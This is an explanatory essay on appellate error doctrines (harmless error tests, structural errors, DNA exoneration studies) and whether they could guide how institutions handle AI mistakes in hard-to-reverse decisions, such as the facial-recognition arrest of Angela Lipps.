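# Error tolerance for AI in decisions that cannot easily be reversed

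## Wrong decisions, appeals and what cannot be undone

Any institution that makes decisions about people will get some of them wrong, and it must decide how much error to tolerate. Courts have centuries-old rules for this. Judges leave some mistakes alone, correct others, and for a few overturn the whole decision without asking whether the mistake affected the outcome. Legal scholars and judges have recently begun to ask whether those rules could also guide institutions that rely on artificial intelligence (AI), a question that matters most when a decision cannot be reversed.

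### The arrest of Angela Lipps

On July 14, 2025, police in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, over a string of bank frauds in and around Fargo, North Dakota, more than a thousand miles away. She says she had never been to the state. She got out of jail on Christmas Eve, after 163 days.

The lead came from the police of West Fargo, a separate city. They use Clearview AI, a face-search tool with a database of billions of photographs from the internet. Sottile reported in CNN's *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* that they searched using the picture on a fake ID from a West Fargo fraud case, and that the software returned a potential suspect with features similar to Lipps's. West Fargo police shared the result with Fargo, where detectives "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had also searched the surveillance photos from the banks. Fargo's police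 chief, Dave Zibolski, admitted this at a press conference covered in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). A fraudster can put anyone's face on a fake card, so even a perfect match to the card would not have identified the woman at the bank counter. West Fargo's detectives had the same lead and decided they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone. Fargo police say they took further investigative steps that did not involve AI, but it is unclear what those were.

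In the Lipps case, the error, the harm and the correction came at different times. The error was complete by July 1, when a North Dakota judge signed the warrant after the case had passed through a detective and a prosecutor's office. The harm began two weeks later and grew over time. According to the lawsuit described in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), Lipps could not pay a $100,000 bond, and she came out of jail to find that she had lost her home and her car. The correction began on December 12, when prosecutors told the detective that the defense had produced bank records that might clear her by placing her in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. The charges were dropped eleven days later.

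The police still had not found the mistake. Zibolski learned only in March 2026 that nobody had searched the surveillance photos. When his department sent them to the state's own intelligence center, it identified other potential suspects.

The false match may not have caused all of the harm. Lipps's complaint says that Tennessee held her for several months while it resolved alleged probation violations from earlier, unrelated conduct. She might have spent some of that time in jail even without the match, though not the months in North Dakota. The correction is also incomplete. The judge dismissed the charges "without prejudice", which means only that prosecutors may file them again, and in March the police said they might. Lipps sued the city and the detective for $10 million in September 2026. Fargo denies her allegations and has asked a federal judge to dismiss the suit, according to Electric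 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

In April 2026 the ACLU of Maryland, a civil liberties group, counted 14 people publicly known to have been wrongfully arrested because US police relied on a false face match. Nobody knows how many other cases there are. One of the 14, Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma, spent six months in jail in 2021 over bank frauds in Maryland. The ACLU says a detective told the court that he had confirmed the match by comparing photographs, without disclosing that it came from face recognition. Comparing photographs is a very weak check on such a match, because the software picks out people who look alike.

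### What an appeal does

Lipps's lawyer used new evidence to get her released. If a jury had already convicted her, new evidence would have been much harder to use because of how appeals work.

An appeal is a request to a higher court to examine a decision and change it. *The Appeals Process*, a DC Courts guide for people without a lawyer, explains that appeal judges review the record, which consists of the filings, transcripts and exhibits from the first proceeding. They hear no witnesses and take no new evidence, and the person appealing has to show a legal error that affected the decision. According to U.S. Courts, federal judges decide more than 80 percent of appeals on written arguments alone. The federal appeal courts handle over 50,000 cases a year and the Supreme Court hears arguments in fewer than 100, so nearly everyone who appeals gets only one appeal.

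One practical reason higher courts don't hear a case again is that the trial judge watched the witnesses and has more practice at finding facts. In *Anderson v City of Bessemer City, North Carolina*, a 1985 ruling, the Supreme Court added that repeating the trial judge's work would probably "contribute only negligibly to the accuracy of fact determination" while consuming a great deal of judicial time. This argument depends on how much accuracy a second look adds and how much time it takes, and either could change once a machine does some of the reading.

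The other reason is finality, the principle that a dispute must end at some point. People rely on judgments when they remarry after a divorce or build a house on land a court has awarded them. Witnesses forget and evidence decays, so a retrial after ten years may be less accurate than the original. Reopening a case also takes court time from people still waiting for a first hearing.

Treating convictions as final can keep innocent people in prison, and DNA testing has exposed some of these cases. *Harmless Errors Are Harming Our Courts' Integrity* (Wetmore, 2026) reviews the cases of 200 people whom DNA cleared after conviction in the United States. They served twelve years on average before exoneration. Very few had argued on appeal that they were factually innocent, and fewer still succeeded, since appeals mostly test whether the trial followed the rules. Courts refused relief to at least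 twelve of them even after preliminary DNA results had excluded them. Leonard McSherry had such a result in 1988, before his sentencing, and a better one in 1991, but a California appeal court still called the evidence against him "overwhelming". He left prison in 2001, when another test matched a different man. The 200 cases show that a wrongful conviction can survive every ordinary layer of review, but they cannot be used to calculate the rate of wrongful conviction, because most crimes leave no DNA to test.

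Some terms that appeal judges use recur in the debate about AI, such as "standard of review", which means how wrong a decision must look before a reviewer may overturn it. In the federal courts, appeal judges usually overturn a finding of fact only if it is "clearly erroneous", but they generally decide questions of law afresh.

A harmless error is a mistake that a reviewing court acknowledges but does not correct because it had too little effect on the outcome. If a judge wrongly let the jury hear gossip, but five reliable witnesses testified to the same fact, the conviction will probably stand.

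When a trial has a structural error, such as a judge who stands to make money from the verdict, the court voids the outcome without asking whether the error changed it. According to the Supreme Court's official summary of *Weaver v. Massachusetts* (2017), such errors affect the framework of the trial itself, and the defendant gets relief automatically if he objected at the time and raised the point on direct appeal.

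### How far a decision can be undone

A wrong payment can be fully or almost fully reversed. An agency that has underpaid a pension can send the missing money with interest, and little harm remains if the pensioner had savings to live on.

A judge can release someone from custody and strike out the charge, but cannot give back the months spent there. Similarly, a court may return a child to her parents after a year in foster care, but by then she is a year older and may have grown attached to someone else. A deported man may win his case and the right to return long after he has lost his job and his lease.

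An execution cannot be reversed, and neither can a treatment decision that kills the patient or a military strike on the wrong house. A later finding of error can lead to compensation for the family or a change in the rules, but it cannot help the person who died.

Delay can push a decision from one of these degrees toward the next. A pension that arrives six months late may be a minor problem for one person but lead to eviction for another. This is why corrections should be quick as well as accurate, and why Lipps's lawyers keep asking how she could stay in jail so long when, they say, the bank records were readily available.

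Legal systems deal with irreversible punishments mainly by reviewing cases before carrying out the sentence. In the United States, prisoners sentenced to death almost always petition a federal court for habeas corpus, a separate proceeding in which a prisoner argues that the detention or sentence is unlawful. This typically delays executions for years. An emergency doctor or an officer choosing a target has no comparable waiting period. The law also deliberately makes wrong acquittals permanent by barring the government from appealing a verdict of not guilty.

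### The errors AI systems make

The mistakes that matter for such decisions fall into five kinds, which sometimes overlap.

- Fabricated authority is a court case or quotation that does not exist, often the product of an AI model, which someone then cites as if it were real. Haber (2026), in *The Invisible Ripple Effect*, finds invented citations in government reports and peer-reviewed publications as well as in lawyers' filings, and argues that they contaminate the body of knowledge that other professionals draw on.
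- Wrong facts are false statements about real things, such as an allegation that nobody made or the wrong outcome for a genuine case.
- Wrong classification puts a person or an object in the wrong category. In October 2025 a security camera with AI software flagged a bag of Doritos in a Baltimore student's pocket as a gun, and officers drew their weapons, forced the 17-year-old to his knees and handcuffed him, as recounted in The Conversation's *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions*. The match that led to Lipps belongs here too, although people did the rest.
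- Omission leaves out something the decision-maker needed, as when a summary of a patient's file does not mention an allergy. The first three kinds are errors of commission: the false thing is there on the page, and a careful reader may catch it. A reader cannot catch an omission without going back to the file.
- System-wide error is one fault in a rule, model or data source that affects every decision it touches. If a benefits program contains a misreading of the income rules, it will miscalculate every claim to which those rules apply. Williams met a small version of the problem: three Maryland counties charged her on the strength of one false match, and she had to clear herself in each.

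### Where AI already takes part

Police forces in dozens of US cities use AI tools, and no public registry lists them all, according to The Conversation. Some score neighborhoods for predicted crime to help commanders decide where to send officers. Others watch cameras for weapons or search for faces. Weapon detectors and similar alert systems typically have a confidence threshold, the level of certainty at which the system raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more real threats but also produces more false alarms. The threshold is therefore already a kind of error limit, but vendors or agencies choose it quietly, whereas standards of proof in court, such as "beyond a reasonable doubt", are public.

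*JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) compares how courts in Brazil, China and the United States use AI. Brazilian courts, which face the world's highest rate of litigation, are building their own generative systems (AI that writes text) for core judicial work. Brazil's rules prohibit some uses, such as predicting from personality traits whether someone will reoffend, and require safeguards for others. In China, software finds similar past cases and drafts judgments, and some regions offer what *JudgeGPT* calls "robojudges". American courts have moved more cautiously, through local pilots and experiments, but judges there have still had to withdraw some rulings that contained quotations invented by AI. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeal judge, told the ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* that such mistakes are worse when judges make them than when lawyers do, because a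 judge's mistake becomes law.

### An analogy with limits

Applying the law of appeals to AI errors is a recent proposal that relies on analogy. There is no single accepted framework, only proposals, some court rulings and measurements collected mostly for other purposes. Aidid (2026), in *Harmless AI Error*, would have criminal courts sort AI errors by an "AI error threshold". Schlegel, in *Rethinking Appellate Review in the Age of AI-Assisted Judicial Decisions*, asks whether appeal courts need a new standard of review for rulings that a judge made with AI. Both write about courts, where the doctrine already applies. A hospital or a welfare office may keep nothing like a trial record, and the person affected may have no right to appeal, so applying the rules there stretches the analogy further.

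The analogy has at least two limits, because judges developed the doctrine for human error in single cases. First, judges know from experience how a tired judge or a prejudiced juror goes wrong, and they can make a fair guess at what a different jury would have done, but Aidid points out that AI methods produce their own kinds of error, which people may find hard to foresee or even detect. Second, a panel that decides one appeal at a time is poorly placed to notice that the same fault affects ten thousand other cases.

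Courts can also apply the doctrine only after a mistake has happened, which can help a prisoner but not the victim of a mistaken strike. Lipps had no judgment to appeal because prosecutors dropped the case before trial. By then she had spent more than five months in jail.

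## How appeal courts decide whether an error mattered

An appeal court that finds a mistake in a trial still has to decide whether to do anything about it. For much of the nineteenth century, English and American judges rarely considered this and usually reversed the judgment if the trial had departed from the correct form.

### From automatic reversal to harmless error

English judges traced the habit to an 1835 ruling, *Crease v. Barrett*, although Wetmore notes that the California judge Roger Traynor thought they had misread it. Parliament tried to stop them in 1873 and again in 1907, when it allowed courts to dismiss an appeal if "no substantial miscarriage of justice has actually occurred". Judges largely carried on as before. English law did not allow a second trial after a reversal, so a guilty defendant could go free because of a paperwork error.

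American courts allowed retrials but were just as strict about form. In 1908 Missouri's highest court threw out a conviction because the indictment lacked the word "the" before "State". Defense lawyers exploited this strictness. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946), trials in many places became "a game for sowing reversible error in the record", which both sides played again at the retrial. Philip Mause, in a law review article on a later harmless error case, adds that courts had to retry cases even when the outcome would be the same.

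In 1919 Congress ordered federal appeal judges to disregard technical errors that "do not affect the substantial rights of the parties". About eighteen states had similar laws by the mid-1920s. Congress did not explain how to tell a technical error from a substantial one, and reversals stayed common for another two decades.

### The five main tests

*Kotteakos* gave the first full explanation of how to decide whether an error mattered. Simon Brown, a broker, had used false applications to get his clients government-insured loans for home renovation. Prosecutors charged 32 people with a single conspiracy, but the evidence showed at least eight separate ones, and most of the people in them were connected only through Brown. The trial judge told the jury that there was only one conspiracy and that the acts of any member counted against all of them. The first appeal court recognized the mistake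 but upheld the convictions because guilt was "so manifest".

The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Wiley Rutledge wrote that a conviction can stand if the judges are sure the error had no effect on the jury or only a very slight one. It cannot stand if the error had a substantial influence, or if the judges are in "grave doubt" about whether it did. When an error would naturally tend to hurt the defendant, the side defending the verdict has to show that it did not. Courts now apply this test to breaches of ordinary legal rules, such as the rules of evidence, if the defendant objected at the time.

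In *Chapman v. California* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court set a stricter test for constitutional errors, which requires the prosecution to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the error did not contribute to the verdict. Ruth Chapman and Thomas Teale had declined to testify at their trial for murdering a bartender, and the prosecutor repeatedly told the jury that their silence pointed to guilt. California law allowed such comments at the time, but the Supreme Court soon declared them unconstitutional. The Court rejected Chapman and Teale's argument that every constitutional error should automatically void a conviction, but it found that the prosecution had not met the new test. The evidence against the two was fairly strong, but the Court thought honest jurors might have acquitted them if they had not heard the comments.

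*Strickland v. Washington* (1984) covers mistakes by the defendant's own lawyer. David Washington had pleaded guilty to three murders in Florida, and his lawyer prepared little for the sentencing hearing and did not ask for a psychiatric examination. Under *Strickland*, a defendant must show that the lawyer's work was unreasonably poor and that it caused prejudice, the legal term for an error's harmful effect on the outcome of a party's case. To prove prejudice, he must show a "reasonable probability" that competent work would have led to a different result. That probability can be less than 50 percent, but it must be high enough to undermine confidence in the outcome. Washington could not show prejudice, and Florida executed him two months after the ruling.

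*Brecht v. Abrahamson* (1993) applies to state prisoners who have lost their appeals and are seeking habeas corpus in a federal court. Brecht's prosecutor had also made improper use of a defendant's silence, and on a direct appeal the state would have had to meet the *Chapman* standard. For habeas cases, the Supreme Court chose the *Kotteakos* standard, which is more lenient toward the state. Its reasons included respect for state courts, finality, and the difficulty of retrying a case years later. The prisoner has to show "actual prejudice", although a judge in grave doubt about whether the error mattered must rule in the prisoner's favor. Congress added a requirement in 1996. If a state court has already found the error harmless, the prisoner must also show that no fair-minded judge could agree with that finding.

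The last test is for forfeiture, the loss of the right to complain of an error because nobody raised it in time. In *United States v. Olano* (1993), two alternate jurors had sat in on the jury's deliberations, against the federal rules, and the defense had not objected. The Supreme Court set out four steps for correcting such an error:

1. There was an error, and the defendant did not deliberately waive the right in question.
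2. The error is plain, meaning clear or obvious.
3. It affected the defendant's substantial rights. The defendant normally has to show prejudice here, and later rulings use *Strickland*'s "reasonable probability".
4. It seriously affects the fairness, integrity or public reputation of judicial proceedings. Even after the first three steps, the appeal court may decline to act if this one is missing.

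Olano lost at the third step because nothing indicated that the alternates had influenced the jury.

Appeal courts are strict about late objections partly to encourage lawyers to object during the trial, when the judge can often fix a mistake in a minute. *Does It Matter Who Objects?*, a Texas Law Review article, argues that people have less reason to prevent errors when they can easily correct them later. This reasoning applies only if the lawyer could have noticed the mistake. A defendant who does not know that software wrote part of the evidence has little chance to object to it.

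### One mistake under all five tests

Suppose the police receive an unsigned letter naming a woman as a robber, and the judge wrongly lets the jury hear it. Suppose also that 80 out of 100 juries would convict her after hearing the letter, and 60 out of 100 would convict her without it. If no jury would acquit her because of the letter, then 60 of the 80 juries that convict would have done so anyway, and the other 20 convict only because of the letter. Since a jury has in fact convicted her, the chance that the letter changed the verdict is 20 out of 80, or 25 percent. If *p* is the chance of conviction without the error and *q* is the chance with it, the chance that the error changed a guilty verdict is (*q* − *p*) / *q*, under the same assumption.

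The table applies the five tests to this letter, starting with the one that allows the least doubt about the outcome. The percentages are illustrative, since the Supreme Court has not put numbers on these tests.

| Test | How the letter reaches the court | Who must show what | Largest tolerated chance that the error changed the verdict (illustrative) | Result at 25 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
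| *Chapman* | Her lawyer objected that she had a constitutional right to question the writer | Prosecution: the error was harmless beyond a reasonable doubt | 5% | Reversible |
| *Kotteakos* | Her lawyer objected only under the ordinary rule against hearsay | Prosecution: fair assurance that the error had no substantial influence | 20% | Reversible |
| *Brecht* | State courts rejected the constitutional objection, and she seeks federal habeas corpus | Prisoner: substantial influence on the verdict, with grave doubt resolved in her favor | 20% | Reversible, if she also clears the 1996 hurdle |
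| *Strickland* | Her lawyer carelessly failed to object | Defendant: poor work by the lawyer and a reasonable probability of a different result | 40% | Harmless |
| *Olano* | Nobody objected, and she complains for the first time on appeal | Defendant: all four steps | 40%, and the court may still decline to act | Harmless |

The 20 percent limit can be this low even though the Supreme Court has described "grave doubt" as an almost even balance, because the doubt is about whether the letter had a substantial influence, and a letter can influence jurors who would have convicted anyway. The order of the rows follows *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), in which the Court held that an error with a "reasonable probability" of changing the result is necessarily harmful under *Kotteakos* too.

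If 72 of the 100 juries would have convicted without the letter, the chance that it changed the verdict falls to 10 percent, and she would get a new trial only under *Chapman*. If only 40 would have convicted without it, the chance is 50 percent and she would pass the outcome part of every test, though she could still lose at the fourth step of *Olano*.

The letter and the jury are the same in every row; only the words her lawyer used and the court she has reached differ. Rutledge listed "what is at stake" among the things judges should consider, but the formal tests are the same for a short prison term and for a death sentence. Anyone who borrows these tests for irreversible decisions would have to add an adjustment for the stakes.

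### Whether the error mattered and whether the defendant is guilty

All five tests concern the effect of an error on the result. Judges often decide instead whether the defendant is guilty anyway. Legal scholars call the two approaches effect-based and guilt-based.

In the robbery example, suppose the police also found the woman's fingerprint on the cash register. A judge using the guilt-based approach might find the fingerprint convincing and stop there. Under the effect-based approach, the judge would also have to consider how this jury used the letter. If the jurors deliberated for three days and asked to hear the letter again, it probably mattered to them, even if the judge finds the fingerprint convincing.

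The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the guilt-based approach in *Kotteakos*. Rutledge wrote that courts should instead judge an error by "the impact of the thing done wrong on the minds of other men". He thought judges could easily forget this when the record convinces them of guilt. In *Chapman*, the Court likewise criticized California's courts for perhaps overemphasizing "overwhelming evidence". But Wetmore cites later rulings in which the Court suggested that overwhelming evidence of guilt can make an error harmless.

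According to *Harmless Error*, an explainer from the criminal justice news site The Appeal, appeal judges "routinely" uphold tainted convictions when they feel confident of guilt. Its main example is Alejandro Garcia-Lagunas, whom federal prosecutors accused of trafficking large amounts of cocaine. He rented a room in a trailer for less than $350 a month, which seemed unlikely for a major dealer, but a detective told the jury that Hispanic traffickers tend to live modestly and send their money home. The appeal court upheld the conviction because it considered this ethnic generalization harmless given the other evidence.

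Judges confuse whether the defendant is guilty with whether the error affected the jury's verdict, partly because the two questions overlap. If 95 of 100 juries would convict without the error, it can change at most five verdicts. Strong evidence of guilt is therefore a good reason to think that an error had little effect. The mistake is for a judge to decide personally whether the defendant is guilty and assume the jury would have reached the same verdict without the error.

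Judges also have to imagine how the trial would have gone without the error, when they already know how the real one ended. *An Empirical Method for Harmless Error* (2015) argues that this knowledge biases them toward upholding the verdict, and that the error itself can distort their judgment. In the study, 489 mock jurors read summaries of three real cases, either with or without the error, and the conviction rates of the two groups were compared. The mock jurors did not know the purpose of the study or how the real trials had ended. This method produces estimates of *p* and *q*, although people reading a summary may react differently from jurors who sit through a trial. Rerunning an AI system without its mistake would be a similar experiment.

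### Right result, wrong reasons

Under a related rule, if a trial judge reaches the right result for the wrong reason, an appeal court will usually uphold it on any ground that the record supports. Florida lawyers call this the "tipsy coachman" rule, after a line from an Oliver Goldsmith poem that a Georgia court quoted in 1879: "The coachman was tipsy, the chariot drove home."

The rule works best for questions of law, which appeal judges decide afresh anyway. If a judge dismisses a lawsuit under the wrong statute, but the plaintiff also filed it two years too late, sending the case back would only delay the same result. The rule works badly when the result depends on a disputed fact or on a choice that the law leaves to the trial judge, because the appeal court would then be making that decision for the first time. Jury verdicts raise another difficulty because juries seldom give reasons.

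US courts do not usually give federal agencies this leeway. Since *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), courts have had to judge an agency's decision on the reasons the agency gave, because Congress entrusted the choice to the agency. If those reasons are bad, the court will usually cancel the decision and send it back for the agency to decide again ("vacate and remand"). A judge's order that relies on a precedent invented by an AI model could therefore survive under the tipsy coachman rule if genuine law supports the same result, while an agency decision that relies on an invented regulation would normally go back to the agency.

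### What DNA exonerations revealed

It is usually impossible to check whether an appeal court was right to call an error harmless, but DNA testing made a partial check possible. Garrett's 2008 study *Judging Innocence* examined the first 200 people in the United States whom DNA cleared after conviction, the same group that Wetmore discusses. Courts had issued written decisions in the appeals or later challenges of 133 of them.

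In 43 of those 133 cases (32 percent), a court relied on harmless error. In some of them this was only a fallback, because the court also thought the complaint had no merit. In 21 cases (16 percent), a court agreed that the complaint had merit but still called the error harmless. Courts referred to the prisoner's guilt in half of the 133 cases, and in 13 they described the evidence of guilt as "overwhelming". One of those 13 cases was Larry Holdren's. Early DNA tests contradicted a forensic expert's testimony about hairs at his trial, and a federal appeal court called the discrepancy "at most harmless error".

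Garrett also matched the 121 exonerees who had written decisions and had not been on death row with 121 other prisoners convicted of the same crimes in the same states, whose cases had no DNA test. Courts reversed 11 of the exonerees' convictions and 12 of the others. They found errors harmless in 26 percent of the comparison cases, a little less often than for the exonerees. (Wetmore mistakenly gives this 26 percent, and some other figures from the comparison group, as results for the exonerees.) The known innocents had no detectable advantage on appeal, though some of the comparison prisoners may have been innocent too.

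Because the sample leaves out innocent people who won their appeals and were freed without a DNA test, it overrepresents failures and cannot show how often harmless error rulings are wrong overall. None of the decisions cited *Brecht*, so the lenient habeas standard cannot explain the failures.

Wetmore describes three exonerees, including Christopher Tapp. Idaho police questioned him repeatedly about a 1996 rape and murder and fed him details of the crime. The state's appeal court agreed that the police had violated his right to a lawyer on four days, but it found the resulting statements harmless, partly because he had made further admissions in later interviews. The real killer confessed in 2019. The court had set aside the tainted statements and treated the rest as independent, although the later admissions may have grown out of the earlier interrogations. A false match from face recognition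 software presents the same difficulty, because removing it from the file does not undo its influence on a detective who has already seen it.

Ron Williamson spent eleven years on death row in Oklahoma for a murder he did not commit, and the state's appeal court found the errors at his trial harmless. Wetmore makes the case look more one-sided than it was by going straight from that ruling to the DNA test that cleared him in 1999. Garrett records that a federal court had already vacated the conviction in 1995 because Williamson's lawyer had served him badly, and had pointed to the weakness of the evidence. A federal appeal court agreed, calling the case against him "hardly overwhelming". The federal judges saw this weakness without any DNA result, in much the same evidence the state court had reviewed.

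The third exoneree, James Tillman, spent sixteen years in prison in Connecticut for a rape. He had complained on appeal about how the court chose the jury and about the judge's instructions on the victim's identification of him. Wetmore argues that the DNA result proved these supposedly harmless errors had contributed to his conviction. But Tillman's innocence proves only that the jury was wrong, and a better instruction might have made no difference to jurors who believed the victim. Wetmore criticizes courts for inferring from a defendant's guilt that an error had no effect, but makes a similar mistake here by inferring from Tillman's innocence that the errors did have one.

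A stricter harmless error test would still miss many of these cases, because an honest witness who picks the wrong man has broken no legal rule. Mistaken eyewitnesses testified against 79 percent of Garrett's 200 exonerees, and no court reversed a conviction because of a challenge to the identification. Wetmore wants courts to consider sending doubtful cases back for a hearing on how reliable the remaining evidence is. Another suggestion is to have jurors record after the verdict how much the disputed evidence mattered to them. If jurors know what swayed them, appeal judges would have a better basis than guessing for deciding whether that evidence affected the verdict.

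### The case for the rule

Returning to automatic reversal would bring back the retrials that Mause describes, and victims would have to testify again, sometimes after memories have faded. Concern about the burden of retrials and the finality of verdicts is strongest when an error is trivial and the case is old. It does little to justify upholding a conviction when the court recognizes a serious error in a close case and guesses that the jury would have convicted anyway.

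The harmless error rule can also be defended by its effect on incentives. Landes and Posner (2001), in *Harmless Error*, built an economic model of the rule and tested it on more than 1,000 defendants who appealed to the federal courts between 1996 and 1998. Appeal courts were more likely to reverse for intentional errors by prosecutors and judges than for accidental ones, which makes sense as deterrence. A prosecutor with overwhelming evidence has little to gain by cheating, and one with a weak case might gain a conviction that way but risks losing it on appeal.

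Landes and Posner also found that appeal courts forgive prosecutors' errors more readily than judges' errors. They suggest this is because jurors pay more attention to the judge, and because a judge who misses a prosecutor's error has quite likely also missed one by the defense, and the two may cancel out. The study covers only what appeal courts did, so it cannot establish that their decisions made prosecutors behave better. The distinction between deliberate and accidental errors is also hard to apply to AI, because an AI model's mistake will usually look accidental even when someone chose to rely on the tool knowing that it often makes such mistakes.

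The rule can weaken incentives in another way. The American Judges Association's *Should We Rethink Harmless Error?* (2020) presents a critique by the legal scholar Justin Murray, who points out that courts often declare an error harmless without deciding whether it was an error. Prosecutors and trial judges then never learn whether they may do the same thing again. Murray proposes that courts also consider whether a reversal would help prevent future errors and whether the error damaged a protected interest other than the outcome, and weigh these benefits of reversal against its drawbacks. A hospital or welfare office that adopted the harmless error rule could avoid part of this problem by recording every AI error it finds, including those that did not change a decision, because the same error might change the next one.

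## Errors that void a decision whatever their effect

Courts void a decision for structural errors no matter how strong the evidence is. Most mistakes in an AI system's output do not resemble these errors. The closest match is when an AI system has in effect decided the case in place of the judge.

### Trial errors and structural errors

In *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court drew the modern distinction between errors that void a conviction automatically and errors that can be harmless. Oreste Fulminante was in prison when another inmate, secretly a paid FBI informant, offered to protect him from other prisoners if he told the truth about his stepdaughter's death. He confessed to killing her. One majority of the justices held that the informant had coerced the confession, and a slightly different majority held that using it at trial was not harmless, so Fulminante got a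 new trial. A third majority, led by Chief Justice William Rehnquist, held that admitting a coerced confession can be harmless in other cases.

Rehnquist reasoned that a trial error happens while the parties present the case to the jury, so a court can weigh it against the rest of the evidence. A structural error instead affects "the framework within which the trial proceeds". He cited sixteen earlier rulings that had treated constitutional violations as trial errors, including serious ones such as wrongly excluding a defendant's own testimony or failing to tell the jury about the presumption of innocence.

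Eight years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Neder v. United States* (1999) listed six structural errors:

- leaving the defendant entirely without a lawyer
- a biased trial judge
- racial discrimination in choosing the grand jury, which decides whether to bring charges
- refusing to let defendants represent themselves
- closing the trial to the public without justification
- giving the jury a faulty definition of reasonable doubt

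The Court has since added two errors: denying defendants the paid lawyer of their choice (2006) and a lawyer admitting a client's guilt against the client's wishes (2018). It also automatically orders a new trial for race or sex discrimination in choosing the trial jury, although by 2017 it had not expressly called this error structural.

A footnote in *Chapman* listed the protection against coerced confessions, along with the right to an impartial judge, among rights that earlier cases had treated as too basic for harmless error. Rehnquist later treated coerced confessions as subject to harmless-error review, even though few kinds of evidence influence a jury more than a confession. An error can therefore put very persuasive evidence before a jury without being structural, which matters for AI output that jurors or judges may find unusually convincing.

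### Why courts skip the question of harm

In *Weaver v. Massachusetts*, Justice Anthony Kennedy gave three reasons why the Court had treated particular errors as structural.

Some errors void a decision whatever their effect because they violate a right that protects an interest other than an accurate verdict. For example, the right to represent oneself exists because people may choose how to defend their own liberty, even though defendants who do so usually raise their chance of conviction. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether violating that right hurt the defendant's chances.

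Another reason is that some effects are too hard to measure. If a judge denies a defendant the lawyer he chose, nobody can know what questions that lawyer would have asked or what plea bargain he might have struck. The prosecution could almost never prove such an error harmless, and Kennedy saw no point in using court time to let it try.

The last reason is that some errors always make a trial fundamentally unfair, as when a defendant who cannot afford a lawyer has to face the prosecution alone. Kennedy added that these reasons overlap, and that an error can be structural even if it does not make the trial unfair in every case.

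Kentel Weaver was 16 when police linked him to a fatal shooting in Boston. Prospective jurors filled the courtroom at his trial, so a court officer turned away his mother and her minister for the two days of jury selection. His lawyer believed the closure was lawful and did not object. Weaver first complained about it five years after his conviction.

The Supreme Court accepted that the closure was a structural error but refused him a new trial. Because he had raised it so late, through a complaint about his lawyer, he had to show a reasonable probability of a different verdict or, the Court assumed for the sake of argument, a fundamentally unfair trial. Kennedy explained that the trial judge had never had a chance to reopen the courtroom, and that a late retrial costs more and is less certain.

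People harmed by a judge's hidden use of AI could easily end up in Weaver's position, because the use may not come to light for years. But Weaver's lawyer could have objected in time, since Weaver's mother told him about the closure during jury selection. Nobody can object in time to an AI draft that the judge has not disclosed, so there is much less reason to hold the delay against the person who complains.

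### When a missing element is harmless

*Neder* shows that a serious trial error need not be structural. Ellis Neder left more than $5 million off his tax returns. To convict him of tax fraud, prosecutors had to prove that his false statements were material, or roughly, capable of influencing the tax authorities. The judge told the jury not to consider materiality and decided it himself, so the jury never found that prosecutors had proved every element of the offense.

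The Supreme Court found the error harmless. Neder had not disputed that the statements were material, and any reasonable jury would have found that $5 million mattered. A retrial would have repeated the issues on which the first jury had received correct instructions. Justice Antonin Scalia warned in dissent that the next step would be for judges to order juries to convict.

The Court distinguished *Sullivan v. Louisiana* (1993), in which the trial judge's incorrect explanation of reasonable doubt undermined everything the jury found. One argument in *Sullivan* was that harmless error review had nothing to examine because there was no valid guilty verdict. The same argument could apply to a ruling that no judge has thought about.

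Under *Neder*, if a defendant had a lawyer and an impartial adjudicator, there is a strong presumption that any other constitutional error can be harmless. An AI error is therefore most likely to count as structural if it casts doubt on whether such an adjudicator decided the case. The Court also classifies errors by type, so each "is either structural or it is not", and the same kind of error cannot be structural for one defendant and ordinary for another.

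### When the wrong person decides

In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a conviction by a village mayor who tried people accused of breaking the state's alcohol laws and earned a fee only if he convicted them. The mayor received $12 for convicting Ed Tumey. Ohio argued that the evidence clearly proved Tumey's guilt, but the Court reversed the conviction because Tumey had a right to an impartial judge whatever the evidence was.

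In *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), the mayor who tried the case was responsible for the finances of a village that depended heavily on fines, though he did not keep the money himself. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the chance of a completely new trial in another court did not cure the problem, because the defendant was entitled to an impartial judge the first time. An agency that lets software decide and offers a human hearing only to people who complain would have to distinguish its system from the one in *Ward*. It could argue that software has no financial interest in the result, though the agency that configured the software may have one.

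*Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016) concerned one biased judge among several. As Philadelphia's district attorney in the 1980s, Ronald Castille had approved a request to seek the death penalty against Terrance Williams. Almost thirty years later, as chief justice of Pennsylvania, he refused to step aside when his court considered whether to reinstate Williams's death sentence. The court reinstated it unanimously, so Castille's vote was not needed for a majority.

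The U.S. Supreme Court still found a structural error, because judges on a panel exchange arguments before they vote and Castille might have persuaded the others. The secrecy of those discussions makes it "neither possible nor productive" to look for his influence, according to the passage quoted in the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS* (2016). Pennsylvania objected that a rehearing might not help, because the remaining judges had already heard Castille's views. Kennedy replied that a remedy should not be denied just because it is incomplete. Judges who have read an AI draft cannot fully forget it either, but they can reconsider the case without the draft in front of them.

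The cases on bias fit AI imperfectly because it has no salary or past career to defend. Three other Supreme Court rulings, about decision-makers who lacked legal authority, fit better.

In *Gomez v. United States* (1989), a magistrate, a junior federal judicial officer with limited powers, selected the jury for a felony trial over the defendants' objection. The Supreme Court held that Congress had not authorized magistrates to do this. It refused to consider whether the error was harmless, because defendants have a basic right to have every critical stage of the trial conducted by someone with authority to preside. Justice John Paul Stevens also doubted that a district judge could repair the problem by reviewing the magistrate's work, since a transcript does not show how jurors behaved. Two years later, the Court allowed magistrates to select felony juries if the defendant consents.

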